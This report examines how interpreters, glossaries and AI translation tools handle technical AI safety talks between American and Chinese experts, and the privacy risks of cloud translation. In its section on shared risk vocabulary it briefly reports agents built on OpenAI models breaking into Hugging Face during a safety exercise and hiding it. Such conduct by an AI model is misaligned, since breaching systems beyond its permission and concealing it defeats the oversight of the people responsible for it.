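In a small study by Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq, students interpreted about 57 per cent of numbers correctly without help and about 87 per cent when the numbers appeared on a screen. But the researchers simulated the tool, so it made no speech-recognition errors. In *Computer-assisted simultaneous interpreting* (2023), Bianca Prandi compared three kinds of help with terms, also with a small group of students. They did best when the term appeared automatically, without their having to search for it.

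A prompt has to arrive before the interpreter needs it. In *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022) delayed the prompts by different amounts and reached the preliminary conclusion that interpreters can cope with a delay of up to about three seconds without losing accuracy or fluency. That delay would suit an interpreter who works four seconds behind the speaker. But the average lags for Su's professionals went as low as 1.2 seconds, so some of them would already have passed the word when the prompt appeared. They could wait for the prompt, but if that makes them finish the sentence late, Chen's results suggest that their interpretation of the next few seconds will suffer.

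The tool also gives the interpreter a number without its meaning. Francesca Frittella watched professionals use one of the newer tools and found that they could read the right figure off the screen and still get the sentence around it wrong. This is the error in Anna's example, where "11" was correct and "fell by" was not. Similarly, a prompt can supply 权重 for "weights", but it can't show whether a Chinese speaker who says 安全 means safety or security.

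### Giving the interpreter more time

Consecutive interpretation lets the interpreter hear a whole argument before starting. Debra Russell compared consecutive and simultaneous interpretation in mock trials with sign language interpreters, and found accuracy above 90 per cent in the consecutive mode and in the 80s in the simultaneous mode. But witnesses give short answers, and when Gile compared the modes in 2001, using a speech and conference interpreters, the consecutive mode showed no such advantage. The choice of mode probably matters less for a prepared talk than for questions and answers, where the interpreter can also ask the speaker what he meant.

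Two days of six-hour meetings give 12 hours. If every speech takes as long to interpret as to give, only six of those hours are original speech, which leaves 30 minutes each for 12 people. The table also includes the case where the Chinese participants follow English directly and only their own remarks need interpretation. Its figures are based on equal speaking time for everyone, half the speech being in Chinese, and no wasted time.

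| Arrangement | New speech in 12 hours | Each of 12 people | Each of 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous interpretation, or one shared language | 12 hours | 60 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Consecutive, Chinese into English only | 8 hours | 40 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Consecutive, both ways | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |

Consecutive interpretation may take slightly less than half the meeting time, because a skilled interpreter is often a little quicker than the speaker. An organiser can also use simultaneous interpretation for presentations and switch to consecutive for the hour in which the group settles the wording of its recommendations, when a wrong word does the most harm. Speakers would lose about 30 minutes of that hour.

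### A word list for one meeting

All these remedies work better with a written list of terms. A useful list gives the interpreter each English term, its Chinese equivalent, an example sentence, and a wrong translation to avoid, such as 安全案例 for "safety case".

AI models can do much of the tedious work of preparing a glossary. Given the participants' published papers, a model can list the technical terms and suggest Chinese equivalents in a few minutes. Someone still has to check them, but at two minutes a term, a list of 150 takes five hours, much less than writing it from scratch. The checker should look for two faults. The model may give one equivalent, with no sign of doubt, where Chinese engineers use two, as they do for "inference". It may also suggest a plausible Chinese term that no engineer uses. Asking the model for a sentence from a real Chinese paper helps with both, if the checker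 looks the paper up.

There seem to be no experiments on AI safety vocabulary, so it is unclear how much such lists improve interpretation. Xu's results suggest a modest gain. They are the closest evidence because her software also extracted terms from documents, although it did not write explanations.

### The nuclear glossary of 2008

American and Chinese arms control scientists faced the same difficulty a generation earlier. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had been meeting a group of Chinese scientists since the late 1980s, and in 2008 the two groups published an English-Chinese and Chinese-English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. They drew up the list together, exchanged draft translations and discussed the ones they disagreed on. Because the glossary runs in both directions and both groups endorsed it, an interpreter could use its translations without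 seeming to favour either side.

A pair of equivalent terms can be correct and still hide a disagreement. American strategists use "deterrence" for discouraging an enemy from doing something and "compellence" for forcing him to do something. The Chinese equivalent of deterrence, 威慑, can cover both. If a Chinese officer says that his country opposes a policy of nuclear 威慑, he may have threats and bullying in mind. The interpreter correctly says "deterrence", and the Americans wonder why he objects to something that China's own nuclear weapons are meant to do.

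Seven years later, the five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers published their own glossary. China had led the work. The glossary contained 227 terms, which critics considered a small result for several years of diplomacy.

### Two glossaries for AI

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence who takes part in it, said at a Brookings event in 2025 that participants soon found they lacked shared definitions of key terms, which limited how precisely they could understand each other. A working group on terminology first met by video in August 2023, according to *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

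At first the two teams wanted one glossary. In September 2023 they discussed 25 entries that were on both their lists and agreed to work out the principles of a joint text, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). They had changed their method by February 2024, when they met in Munich to go through the first six terms. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared definitions their governments' agencies had already published, rather than looking for a lowest common denominator.

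The result was two parallel glossaries. The American one came out on 30 August 2024, and its team added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026, according to Brookings (2024). The additions followed another meeting in Munich in February 2025. The two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk there, and each then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). By June 2026 each side had published three reports on terminology, according to a Tsinghua CISS report from that month.

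The table paraphrases four entries from the American glossary and from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

| Term | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The system gives evidence or reasons that users, developers and auditors can understand, and these reflect how it produced the output | The system shows its reasoning clearly enough for people to understand and trust its conclusions. It need not prove that its choice was the best one |
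| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage the system's decisions and output | Human judgement is part of every stage from research to use, and people can intervene, suspend the system or end its operation |
| Meaningful human control | Operators decide consciously, with enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and have a tested weapon and proper training | Not an official military term. People confirm critical steps, such as verifying a target and launching a strike |
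| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override them | Some are acceptable and some are not. The unacceptable kind is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people predict |

The Chinese and American entries for explainability are similar. Both require an explanation to come from what the system actually did, so a chatbot that invents a pleasing reason afterwards should fail under either. They differ on the purpose of an explanation, which in the Chinese entry includes trust. Suppose an explanation shows an auditor that a medical system relied on the patient's postcode, and she rightly stops trusting the system. The explanation succeeds by the American definition but fits the Chinese one awkwardly. Neither glossary has an entry for "interpretability",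 so they don't help an interpreter who hears 可解释性 choose between the two English words.

Controllability could cause more trouble. The Chinese entry includes the power to switch a system off, which the American glossary covers under "governability". If a joint statement promised "controllable AI", a Chinese reader could expect an off switch, but an American who checked the American glossary would not find one under that term.

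The entries for "human control" affect how to interpret the promise about military decisions that Bessent reported. The officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets does confirm the strike, which may satisfy the Chinese entry. Under the American entry, it also matters whether he had enough information to know that the strike was lawful. "Human control" isn't official American language either. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the American glossary.

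The American and Chinese entries for autonomous weapons differ greatly. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working stop button is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. It doesn't meet one of the Chinese conditions for an unacceptable weapon, so a ban on "unacceptable autonomous weapons" might not cover it. Both governments could sign such a ban in good faith despite their different definitions.

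### What the AI glossaries leave out

Only six of the 26 numbered entries in the 2024 Tsinghua glossary describe the technology itself, including machine learning and neural networks. Most of the others concern weapons, unmanned vehicles and military command. The ten later American additions cover risks and crises, such as loss of control and unintentional escalation. An interpreter will find no entries for fine-tuning, jailbreaks, inference or safety cases, terms that Anna and Lin use all morning.

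The glossaries consist of definitions and were not meant as word lists for interpreters. The English edition of the Chinese glossary doesn't print the Chinese terms beside the English ones, though it sometimes notes that a match is poor. For example, the nearest Chinese concept to "chain of command" is "command relationship". To an American officer, a "decision point" is a place and time at which he expects to make a decision, but the entry describes a concept closer to decision-making in general.

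Even people who share a first language may not use a word as their side's glossary defines it. The American glossary counts a risk as existential if it could permanently harm at least a fifth of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or habitable land unusable. Many AI safety researchers use the term only for human extinction or a disaster from which humanity could never recover. When one of them says "existential", a Chinese official who has studied the American glossary will think of something far less severe.

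Terms can also change while experts are defining them. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that requires the US government to use "super intelligence" and stop recognising the term "artificial intelligence". The American glossary defines "artificial intelligence" from Pentagon documents and includes a warning that official policy will supersede its definitions.

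### Does writing a glossary bring people together?

Guest and colleagues suggest that making a glossary could itself promote cooperation on AI safety. They cite Michael Wheeler, who studied unofficial nuclear talks with China and thought the 2008 glossary had helped in this way.

It is difficult to test whether glossaries improve relations, because the groups that made them had already been meeting for years. The nuclear scientists had met for about 20 years before they published theirs, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been talking for almost four when they set up a working group. Groups on bad terms are unlikely to spend a year on definitions, so a finished glossary may be a sign of good relations more than a cause. Later events don't settle the question. In 2011 the American and Chinese governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016,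 but nobody can say whether it would have opened without a glossary. In 2024 China suspended official arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and a glossary could hardly have prevented that.

The evidence better supports a smaller claim, that people who write definitions side by side discover where they differ. Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese glossary, told China Daily that comparing definitions let participants map where their perceptions of risk diverge, and that the aim was to learn why. Shanahan similarly reports that the two sides in the military talks grasped their differences only in writing. Both spent years on the projects they describe and can be expected to see value in them, but the definitions are public, so anyone can check that the differences are there.

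Parallel glossaries, in which each side writes its own definitions, are also the best answer to the objection that an agreed word can hide a disagreement. A joint glossary carries that risk because its drafters have to find wording that everyone accepts. Parallel glossaries avoid it as long as people read both. China Daily described the two sides' work as a "shared glossary" that provides a common framework, and did not mention that they had written separate definitions.

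Governments sometimes want a word that each can read in its own way, as with the two versions of the 1979 communiqué. A precise glossary would have made that agreement harder to reach. Track II participants have less reason to want such ambiguity, since they don't need a text that both governments can sign.

### Shared words for AI risk

After the September 2026 summit, the Chinese scholar Liu Chong proposed that the official dialogue should begin with vocabulary. Liu directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Choi reported his argument to Korean readers in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, crediting the South China Morning Post.

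Liu thinks AI changes too fast for fixed red lines, and that the two countries should adjust their response as the danger changes. To do this, they need common terms that officials, companies and researchers all understand. He asks at what point a system's independent action becomes dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as an incident, and when growing risk should make a developer slow or stop training. He doesn't think the two countries need to share their models or adopt the same industrial policy.

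Choi's report of Liu's proposal illustrates the problem. Korean, like English, has separate words for safety and security, so Choi had to choose one and used 보안사고, "security incidents". Chinese uses 安全 for both, so if Liu wrote or said 安全事件, as a Chinese expert probably would, he may have meant accidents as well.

In Lianhe Zaobao's *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路*, Oxford researcher Huw Roberts says that if China and the United States could jointly clarify what counts as "loss of control", this would be more important progress than a hotline. An article from Tsinghua CISS proposes borrowing the International AI Safety Report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks). This would save time, since experts from many countries have already argued over them. But the categories are broad, so two officials could agree that an incident was a malfunction and still disagree about whether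 it was serious enough to report.

Delegations could test a definition better by applying it to real cases. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. The American glossary defines loss of control as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. Nobody was directing these agents towards Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still shut them down once it noticed, so one official might call this a loss of control and another a failure of supervision. If both delegations sorted the same ten cases before they met, they could spend the meeting on the ones they had sorted differently.

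## How well do AI translation tools handle technical discussion?

An organiser who can't find interpreters with the right vocabulary may turn to an AI translation tool, which needs no booth or briefing call. In early 2026 the best tools translated a prepared speech about AI into Chinese better than most of the interpreters who tried it, but did worse than most of them on an unscripted interview. Nobody seems to have tested such tools on Chinese and Western experts arguing about machine learning, and even an accurate translation may not make a conversation easier.

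### From the microphone to the screen

Most tools run separate programs in sequence, a design engineers call a cascade. Speech recognition transcribes the speech, machine translation translates the transcript, and speech synthesis reads the translation aloud if listeners want audio. Developers can improve one program without changing the others, and they can use the transcript to find where a mistake began. But each program receives only the previous program's output. If each of three programs handled 95 sentences in 100 correctly and never repaired an earlier mistake, only about 86 in 100 would be correct at the end.

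In an October 2023 speech on AI, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, mentioned "the raw computing power" that the work requires. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, ran a recording of the speech through five commercial tools. One tool transcribed the phrase as "rule computing power" and another as "real computing power", and both errors carried over into the Chinese. "Rule computing power" became 有规则的计算能力 (computing power that has rules), which a Chinese official at a meeting on AI safety could easily take to mean regulated computing power.

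The newer design, called end-to-end, uses a single model to translate speech directly into text or speech in another language. It doesn't depend on a transcript, so in principle it can use the tone and pauses that a transcript leaves out. Training such a model requires recordings paired with translations, which are scarce, according to Lu and Fantinuoli (2025) in *Machine and Computer-assisted Interpreting*.

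A single speech model can still mistake one word for another. *RASST* (Luo, Ouyang and Li, 2026) gives an example from a research talk about "masked language models", which learn by filling in hidden words. The paper's baseline, which is such a speech model, translated the term as 大规模语言模型, "massive language models", perhaps because it misrecognised "masked". The Chinese phrase is a common name for the technology behind chatbots, so a listener would have no reason to doubt it.

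Neither single models nor chains have clearly proved better. Lu and Fantinuoli cite single models that match or beat chains, but chains dominated the 2026 round of IWSLT, an annual conference on spoken language translation where research teams run their systems on the same recordings. Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) report in *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* that only one team entered a single model for simultaneous translation.

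### Why a faster translation is often a worse one

Suppose Professor Lin says, 外部评审没有批准、得分又超过20%的模型，我们不会发布. In the Chinese word order, this is "models that outside reviewers have not approved and that also score above 20 per cent, we will not release". The refusal comes last, whereas an English sentence would normally begin "We will not release". A tool that starts translating at once therefore has to either keep Lin's order or guess the verb before he says it.

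Some early systems always stayed a fixed number of words behind the speaker. They had to guess any verb that came late in the sentence unless that number was large, which made the translation lag badly. Koshkin and colleagues built a model that outputs either a piece of text or a "wait" signal every 80 milliseconds. When they made the wait signal less likely, the translation came sooner but was often worse.

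But the trade-off isn't fixed. The same researchers then trained the model on examples in which it had fallen behind and had to catch up. Its average delay from English into German fell by about a second and a half, and its translation scores rose. Engineers can still find improvements of this kind, but a tool that hasn't received the end of Lin's sentence can only predict it.

Some translation problems are harder to see in captions because a tool can revise the text after displaying it. Ding scored only the final text, so readers may have seen earlier versions that were not scored. A tool that speaks the translation through a headset can't revise what listeners have already heard.

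### Scientific talks and marked terms

The test material closest to a technical discussion comes from computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. In 2023 Elizabeth Salesky and colleagues published a test set of talks from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Translators put the talks into ten languages, including Mandarin, and the set marks the technical terms. The talks still differ from a debate because the presenters recorded them beforehand and nobody interrupted.

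The test recordings in 2026 also included ACL talks. Koshkin and colleagues used the recordings to compare their own small model, Hikari, with commercial systems and the conference entries. They tested German, Japanese and Russian but not Chinese. BLEU and COMET are automatic measures of translation quality. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within one language.

| System | Translating into | Delay in seconds | BLEU | COMET |
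|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo (a chain entered at IWSLT) | German | 4.4 | 45.0 | 0.93 |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate (OpenAI) | German | 4.5 | 36.3 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Live (Google) | German | 2.9 | 26.1 | 0.84 |
| Hikari | German | 1.4 | 29.1 | 0.79 |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | Japanese | 5.4 | 31.5 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Live | Japanese | 2.4 | 38.8 | 0.73 |
| Hikari | Japanese | 2.5 | 34.9 | 0.65 |

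These delays are in the same range as those of the human interpreters Chen studied, though she measured delay differently. For German, the slower systems also had the higher COMET scores. For Japanese, the two measures rank Google's and OpenAI's systems in opposite order, and Koshkin and colleagues say that only human judges could settle such cases.

The simultaneous translation task at IWSLT 2025 included English into Chinese. Organisers judged systems on quality and delay over long, uncut recordings. Across all the tasks at IWSLT, 32 teams took part (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign*).

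The best recent evidence on technical terms in Chinese comes from Luo and colleagues, who used five of the ACL talks that Salesky's group had prepared. During each talk, a small search program compared roughly the last two seconds of sound with a glossary and passed the ten closest entries to their model. They also trained the model on examples where every suggested term was wrong, so that it would learn to ignore bad suggestions.

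Giving the model a glossary raised the share of terms it translated correctly by more than ten percentage points at nearly every delay tested, and by as much as 16, across Chinese, German and Japanese. With the glossary, it even did better on terms than a model that could process the whole talk before translating it.

Luo and colleagues tried two glossaries, and both helped a great deal. The first came with the test set and already contained the translations that the test looked for, so its result probably overstates the benefit in practice. They extracted the second from the presenters' own papers, as an organiser could do with papers by Anna and Lin. The search still missed some terms, with the right entry among the ten suggestions about 93 per cent of the time for the second glossary and about 81 per cent for the first.

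Following a glossary is hard for AI models even without time pressure. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models translating written scientific texts from English into Turkish still fell well behind human experts in using the experts' terms.

### What the scores leave out

Most of these figures come from software that compares a tool's output with an existing human translation. This method is inexpensive and lets researchers test dozens of systems, but each measure leaves out something that matters in a meeting.

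| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Strings of words that the output shares with the earlier translation | A good translation in different words loses points, and one wrong character in a figure costs almost nothing |
| COMET | A trained model's estimate of how well the output conveys the meaning | Which sentence went wrong, and whether it was an important one |
| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and added words in a transcript | "Um" counts as much as "not" |
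| Term accuracy | Whether the expected translation of a term appears in the sentence | Whether the rest of the sentence is right, and whether another term would do as well |
| Delay | How far the output lags behind the speech | Whether captions change afterwards, and how long people need to read them |

If a tool translated Anna's fall "to 11" per cent as a fall "by 11" per cent, only one Chinese character would be wrong, so the BLEU score would barely drop. Term accuracy wouldn't drop at all, because "jailbreak" and "red team" would still be translated correctly.

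Automatic measures can also be unfair to human interpreters, who shorten what they hear on purpose. Ding cites a 2024 study in which one leading measure gave outputs lower scores the more they summarised the speech. A 2026 study found that machines covered more of what the speakers said than professional interpreters did, but cautioned that its measure could count skilful shortening as an omission.

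Conference organisers know about these limits. IWSLT's *Offline ST track*, in which systems may process a whole recording before translating it, ranks entries by COMET, but people also evaluate each team's best entry.

### Eight wrong terms in 400

Suppose that speakers at a meeting use technical terms 400 times in a day, and a tool translates 98 per cent of them correctly, which is an invented and generous figure. The tool would make eight errors, compared with about 172 into Chinese at the rate of Xu's students.

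But the listeners don't know which eight are wrong. Someone who knows both languages would have to check all 400, which takes more than an hour at ten seconds each. Any listener would notice some errors, such as when one tool in Ding's test translated Google's Sycamore quantum computer as Google becoming a towering tree, but they would not notice "massive language models" in place of "large language models".

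How the errors are spread also matters. If they fall at random, about one in ten recommendations that depend on five terms would contain a wrong term. But the tool might instead translate "uplift" wrongly every time and get everything else right. If Anna says it eight times, the tool still scores 98 per cent, and Lin misunderstands her main finding throughout the day.

An interpreter who is unsure of a term may hesitate, keep the English word or ask the speaker. But a wrong caption usually looks the same as a right one, and Anna, who knows no Chinese, has nothing to check it against.

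### Five tools against 26 interpreters

Ding's comparison is the most useful for AI safety talks because both of her recordings were about AI. One was about 15 minutes of Sunak's speech, which he read from a text. The other was about 14 minutes of an interview that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. She split each recording in two.

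The tools were the public versions of Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao as of late February 2026. Ding identifies them only by letter in the results so that nobody can rank the products. Fourteen professional interpreters and 12 advanced students interpreted the same recordings from English into Chinese. They learned the topic only on arrival and had live English captions for half of their work.

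Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, divided each text into about 25 key messages and looked for errors that would change what a listener understood. A major error counted as one point and a minor error as a fifth of a point. To hide which transcripts came from machines, Ding removed the tools' names and mixed their transcripts with human ones. The table shows how many of the 26 interpreters each tool beat.

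| Tool | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22 | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 19 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 18 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of tool matters a great deal, since two of the five did worse than every student on every recording. Even the tool that did best on the speech scored near the bottom of the human range on the interview.

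Interpreters and tools also made different kinds of mistakes. On the second part of the speech, tool B scored about the same as the eight best interpreters. It left out no minor details, while the interpreters each left out about ten on average, including items from lists. But B made four major errors of meaning, compared with an average of 1.2 for the interpreters. Ding points out that an omission leaves listeners with less information, while a distortion gives them wrong information without any sign of the error, though she didn't test this on real listeners.

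Speech recognition caused between about 63 and 88 per cent of the tools' major errors on the speech, depending on the tool. On the first part of the interview, this share fell to 18 per cent for B and 27 per cent for C. In most of their major errors there, these two tools recognised the words but got the meaning wrong. When Amodei said that the "march" of progress had been constant, for instance, four of the five tools, but none of the interpreters, translated it as the month of March.

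Another error could have caused trouble at a real meeting. Amodei said that some "engineering leads" at Anthropic no longer write code. Tool E transcribed "leads" as "leaks", and its Chinese translation had him saying that engineering information had leaked inside the company and asking who had done it.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Each kind of speech is represented by one recording, so the interview may have been harder because of Amodei's speed or the two voices rather than because it was unscripted. Both men are native speakers with standard accents, and neither used much specialised vocabulary. An accented speaker or a dense discussion of evaluations would probably be harder for the tools. Interpreters would also do better with a week's preparation, which the ones in this comparison didn't have. Ding trains interpreters for a living and scored the results with one colleague,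 but she hid the tools' identities and reports where they did better than the interpreters.

Other recent comparisons are mixed. In a 2026 Polish-English study that Ding cites, professionals did best, followed by students and then machines. Lu and Fantinuoli write that the newest systems often match or surpass human benchmarks, and cite a 2024 system called CLASI that conveyed 81.3 per cent of the information from Chinese into English. But Ding notes that the CLASI study took its human threshold from earlier publications and had no interpreters work on the same speeches.

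Anna depends on translation from Chinese into English, for which there is less recent evidence. Yao, Liu and colleagues, in *Syntactic complexity as a discriminator between machine and human interpreting*, ran the Chinese side of government press conferences from 2014 to 2023 through iFlytek's tool and compared its English with the professional interpreters'. Their software could tell the two apart about 76 per cent of the time from sentence structure alone. The machine tended to string clauses together, while the interpreters reorganised them. This suggests that Anna would find the machine's English harder to follow, but the researchers did not measure whether it was correct.

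### Text that nobody said

Speech recognition can also produce sentences that the speaker never said. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on thousands of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and more than a third of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common in recordings with longer silences. The researchers didn't find the same problem in competing products.

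At that rate, if six hours of discussion were cut into ten-second pieces, about 20 would contain invented text. But Whisper has changed since then, and many of the speakers had unusual difficulty speaking. The finding about silences is still relevant, since a participant searching for an English word may pause for several seconds.

No comparable rate for the tools of 2026 seems to be public. Researchers usually report the word error rate, which counts an invented word like any other mistake. Koshkin and colleagues collected figures for five recent models, which had word error rates of 3 to 8 per cent on TED talks and 11 to 13 per cent on companies' earnings calls. Earnings calls are the better guide to safety dialogues, because executives and analysts discuss names and figures and answer questions. At 150 words a minute, an 11 per cent rate means about 16 errors a minute, though many will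 be trivial.

When a tool transcribes speech and then translates the transcript, the translation step can make invented content harder to spot by turning a garbled transcript into a fluent sentence. The question about who had leaked Anthropic's information arose this way. If participants can see the English transcript beside the Chinese translation, someone may notice that neither matches what Amodei said.

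### Does the conversation improve?

The studies above measure how well a tool translates what one person says. People in a conversation also need to settle on shared names for things, notice misunderstandings and reply in time.

In 2006 Naomi Yamashita and Toru Ishida had eight pairs of people from China, Korea and Japan describe figures to each other by text chat, sometimes in English and sometimes in their own languages with machine translation. People doing such a task normally settle on a short name for each figure and keep using it, but the pairs had trouble doing this with machine translation. If one person copied the other's word, the machine might translate it back as a different word, and it didn't always translate a word the same way from one message to the next.

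Machine translation is much better than it was then, and current systems can take earlier sentences into account. But translating a phrase into another language and back can still change it. Anna's "inference compute" could come back as "reasoning power". If she and Lin agree to say "running compute" instead, the tool may turn that into something else. An interpreter can write the agreed phrase on her notepad. Some tools accept a glossary, but someone would have to update it during the meeting.

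In a 2013 study by Hao-Chuan Wang, Susan Fussell and Dan Cosley, Chinese and American participants brainstormed together by text. The Chinese participants produced more ideas when they could write in Chinese than when they had to write in English, but the translated messages were harder to understand. Translation could still help Lin. In English he managed only "I think maybe this score is not reliable", while even a clumsy translation of his full objection would include the reason and the remedy.

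In 2014 Ge Gao, Yamashita and colleagues studied automatic transcripts, which display an English conversation as English text. They had 14 groups of native and non-native speakers tell stories together. In half of the groups only the non-native speakers saw the transcript, and in the other half everyone did. When everyone saw it, native speakers spoke more clearly, and both sides rated the communication higher. If Anna sees "rule computing power" on the screen, she can correct it at once. It therefore makes sense for AI captions to show everyone the speaker's own words beside the translation.

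A separate experiment by Gao and others that year suggests a social benefit. People who believed a machine was translating tended to blame it, rather than their partner, for messages that made no sense. Lin's colleagues may judge him less harshly for an odd caption than for an odd sentence of his own. But if the machine translates him correctly and they still don't follow, they may blame the machine and never ask what he meant.

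Translation delay makes it harder to join a discussion. If a tool runs 4.5 seconds behind in each direction, Anna will wait at least nine seconds after she stops talking to hear Lin's reply, even if he needs no time to think. In that time, an American may have asked the next question. Simultaneous interpreters cause a similar delay, so a chair who keeps a list of speakers is just as useful with a tool as with interpreters.

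Translation tools can also confuse speakers when several people talk. None of the five that Ding tested showed who was speaking. When Amodei thanked the interviewer for having him and she replied "Not at all", tool B merged the two remarks into a Chinese sentence thanking her for not having him attend in person. Organisers could reduce such errors by giving each participant a microphone and keeping the channels separate, if the tool can handle separate channels.

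Tone is another weak point. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems carry over what a speaker means to convey, not only the words. The best system scored 1.2 points below humans on a five-point scale. At a safety dialogue, tone may distinguish a firm refusal from a polite doubt.

No one seems to have repeated the group experiments with the speech tools of 2026, let alone with Chinese and American experts. The early findings come from small groups doing simple tasks with much worse technology. The advantage of thinking in one's own language should still hold, since it doesn't depend on the technology. It is unknown how much confusion current tools would add.

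### Speeches and debates at public events

Large AI events are mostly speeches, which suit translation tools because one person talks at a time, into a good microphone, and often from a written text. Sunak's speech, given days before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, is typical of what leaders say at such meetings.

India's government, which hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, runs its own AI translation platform, Bhashini, for the country's many languages. In December 2023, Prime Minister Narendra Modi used it in Varanasi so that visitors from Tamil Nadu could hear part of his Hindi speech in Tamil. This is a sensible use, because no organiser could provide interpreters for all of India's language pairs, and a translation that misses the occasional sentence is better than none. But no error counts from that speech or from the New Delhi summit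 seem to be public, so we can't tell how accurate the translation was.

Stage demonstrations are poor evidence of how well AI translation works. In 2018 an interpreter at an innovation forum in Shanghai complained that a screen with the logo of the Chinese company iFlytek was showing a transcript of the Chinese interpretation that he and his colleague were giving, and that the audience would take it for machine translation. The company replied that it had never claimed to replace the interpreters. Whoever was right, the audience could not have judged the technology from the screen.

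An independent evaluation was less favorable. According to Ding, the World Health Organization's interpretation team found in 2025 that Wordly, a commercial tool, translated into Chinese at well below an acceptable standard. Interpreters have an interest in finding such tools inadequate, and newer versions may do better. But this team tested the tool in the kind of multilingual institution that might buy it.

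An organiser also doesn't need live translation for a prepared speech. If the speaker sends the text a day early, a translator can put it into Chinese and an assistant can scroll it on a screen during the speech. So the tools work best in a situation where a meeting already has a good alternative to them.

Most of a Track II meeting is closer to Amodei's interview than to Sunak's speech, and harder to interpret than either. Participants interrupt each other, leave sentences unfinished and refer to earlier remarks, and many speak English with an accent. Lu and Fantinuoli list overlapping speech, accents, new words and proper names among the persistent difficulties for machine interpreting, and a morning's discussion of AI evaluations contains all of them. To test a tool, an organiser could record an hour of English discussion among volunteers, run it through the tool, and ask a bilingual researcher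 to mark the errors in meaning. This would take about a day, and the results would apply to the vocabulary and accents likely at the real meeting.

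## What risks do AI translation tools add in a confidential meeting?

An AI translation tool usually sends everything people say in the room to a company's servers. The company may keep some of it for weeks, and a government may be able to demand it. Nobody seems to have reported a leak through such a tool at an AI safety talk, but similar tools have exposed private conversations elsewhere. The tools also make mistakes, and nobody in the room can be held responsible for them.

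### Where the audio goes

Suppose Anna and Professor Lin meet in Singapore. The organiser uses an app to show live captions, which a small events company built on OpenAI's translation model. Anna mentions that her laboratory's unreleased model failed a test last week, and the Chinese translation appears on the screen a few seconds later.

| Where her words go | Who could read or hear them | What may stay behind |
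|---|---|---|
| The microphone and the organiser's laptop | The organiser, the technician, anyone who has hacked the laptop | A recording, if a person or an app makes one |
| The venue's internet connection | Nobody, normally, because of encryption | A record that the laptop contacted a certain company |
| The events company | Its staff, if the audio passes through its servers | Audio and text, depending on its terms |
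| OpenAI | Staff who review logs for misuse | By default, logs for up to 30 days |
| The screen, and listeners' phones | Everyone in the room | Photographs, saved captions, transcripts sent by email |

Encryption protects speech only in transit, because a model can't translate audio that is still encrypted. OpenAI uses another company, Cloudflare, to decrypt traffic to its American and European addresses. Several companies can therefore handle a speaker's words, even though the organiser signed a contract with only one.

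OpenAI does not train its models on developers' data unless they opt in, but it keeps logs to catch misuse, and these can include what people said. It keeps the logs beyond 30 days if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. An AI safety meeting may be more likely to be reviewed than a sales meeting, because a discussion of biological attacks and jailbreaks contains many of the words that a misuse filter presumably looks for.

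The legal exception applied in 2025, when a New York court hearing a copyright case brought by news publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve data that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted for months. It did not affect customers with "zero data retention", under which OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or answers after processing a request, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). An organiser has to apply for this, and OpenAI may withdraw it for particular models after written notice. OpenAI also wrote in August 2026 that some recent deployments of frontier models had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring. An organiser should therefore reread the terms before each meeting.

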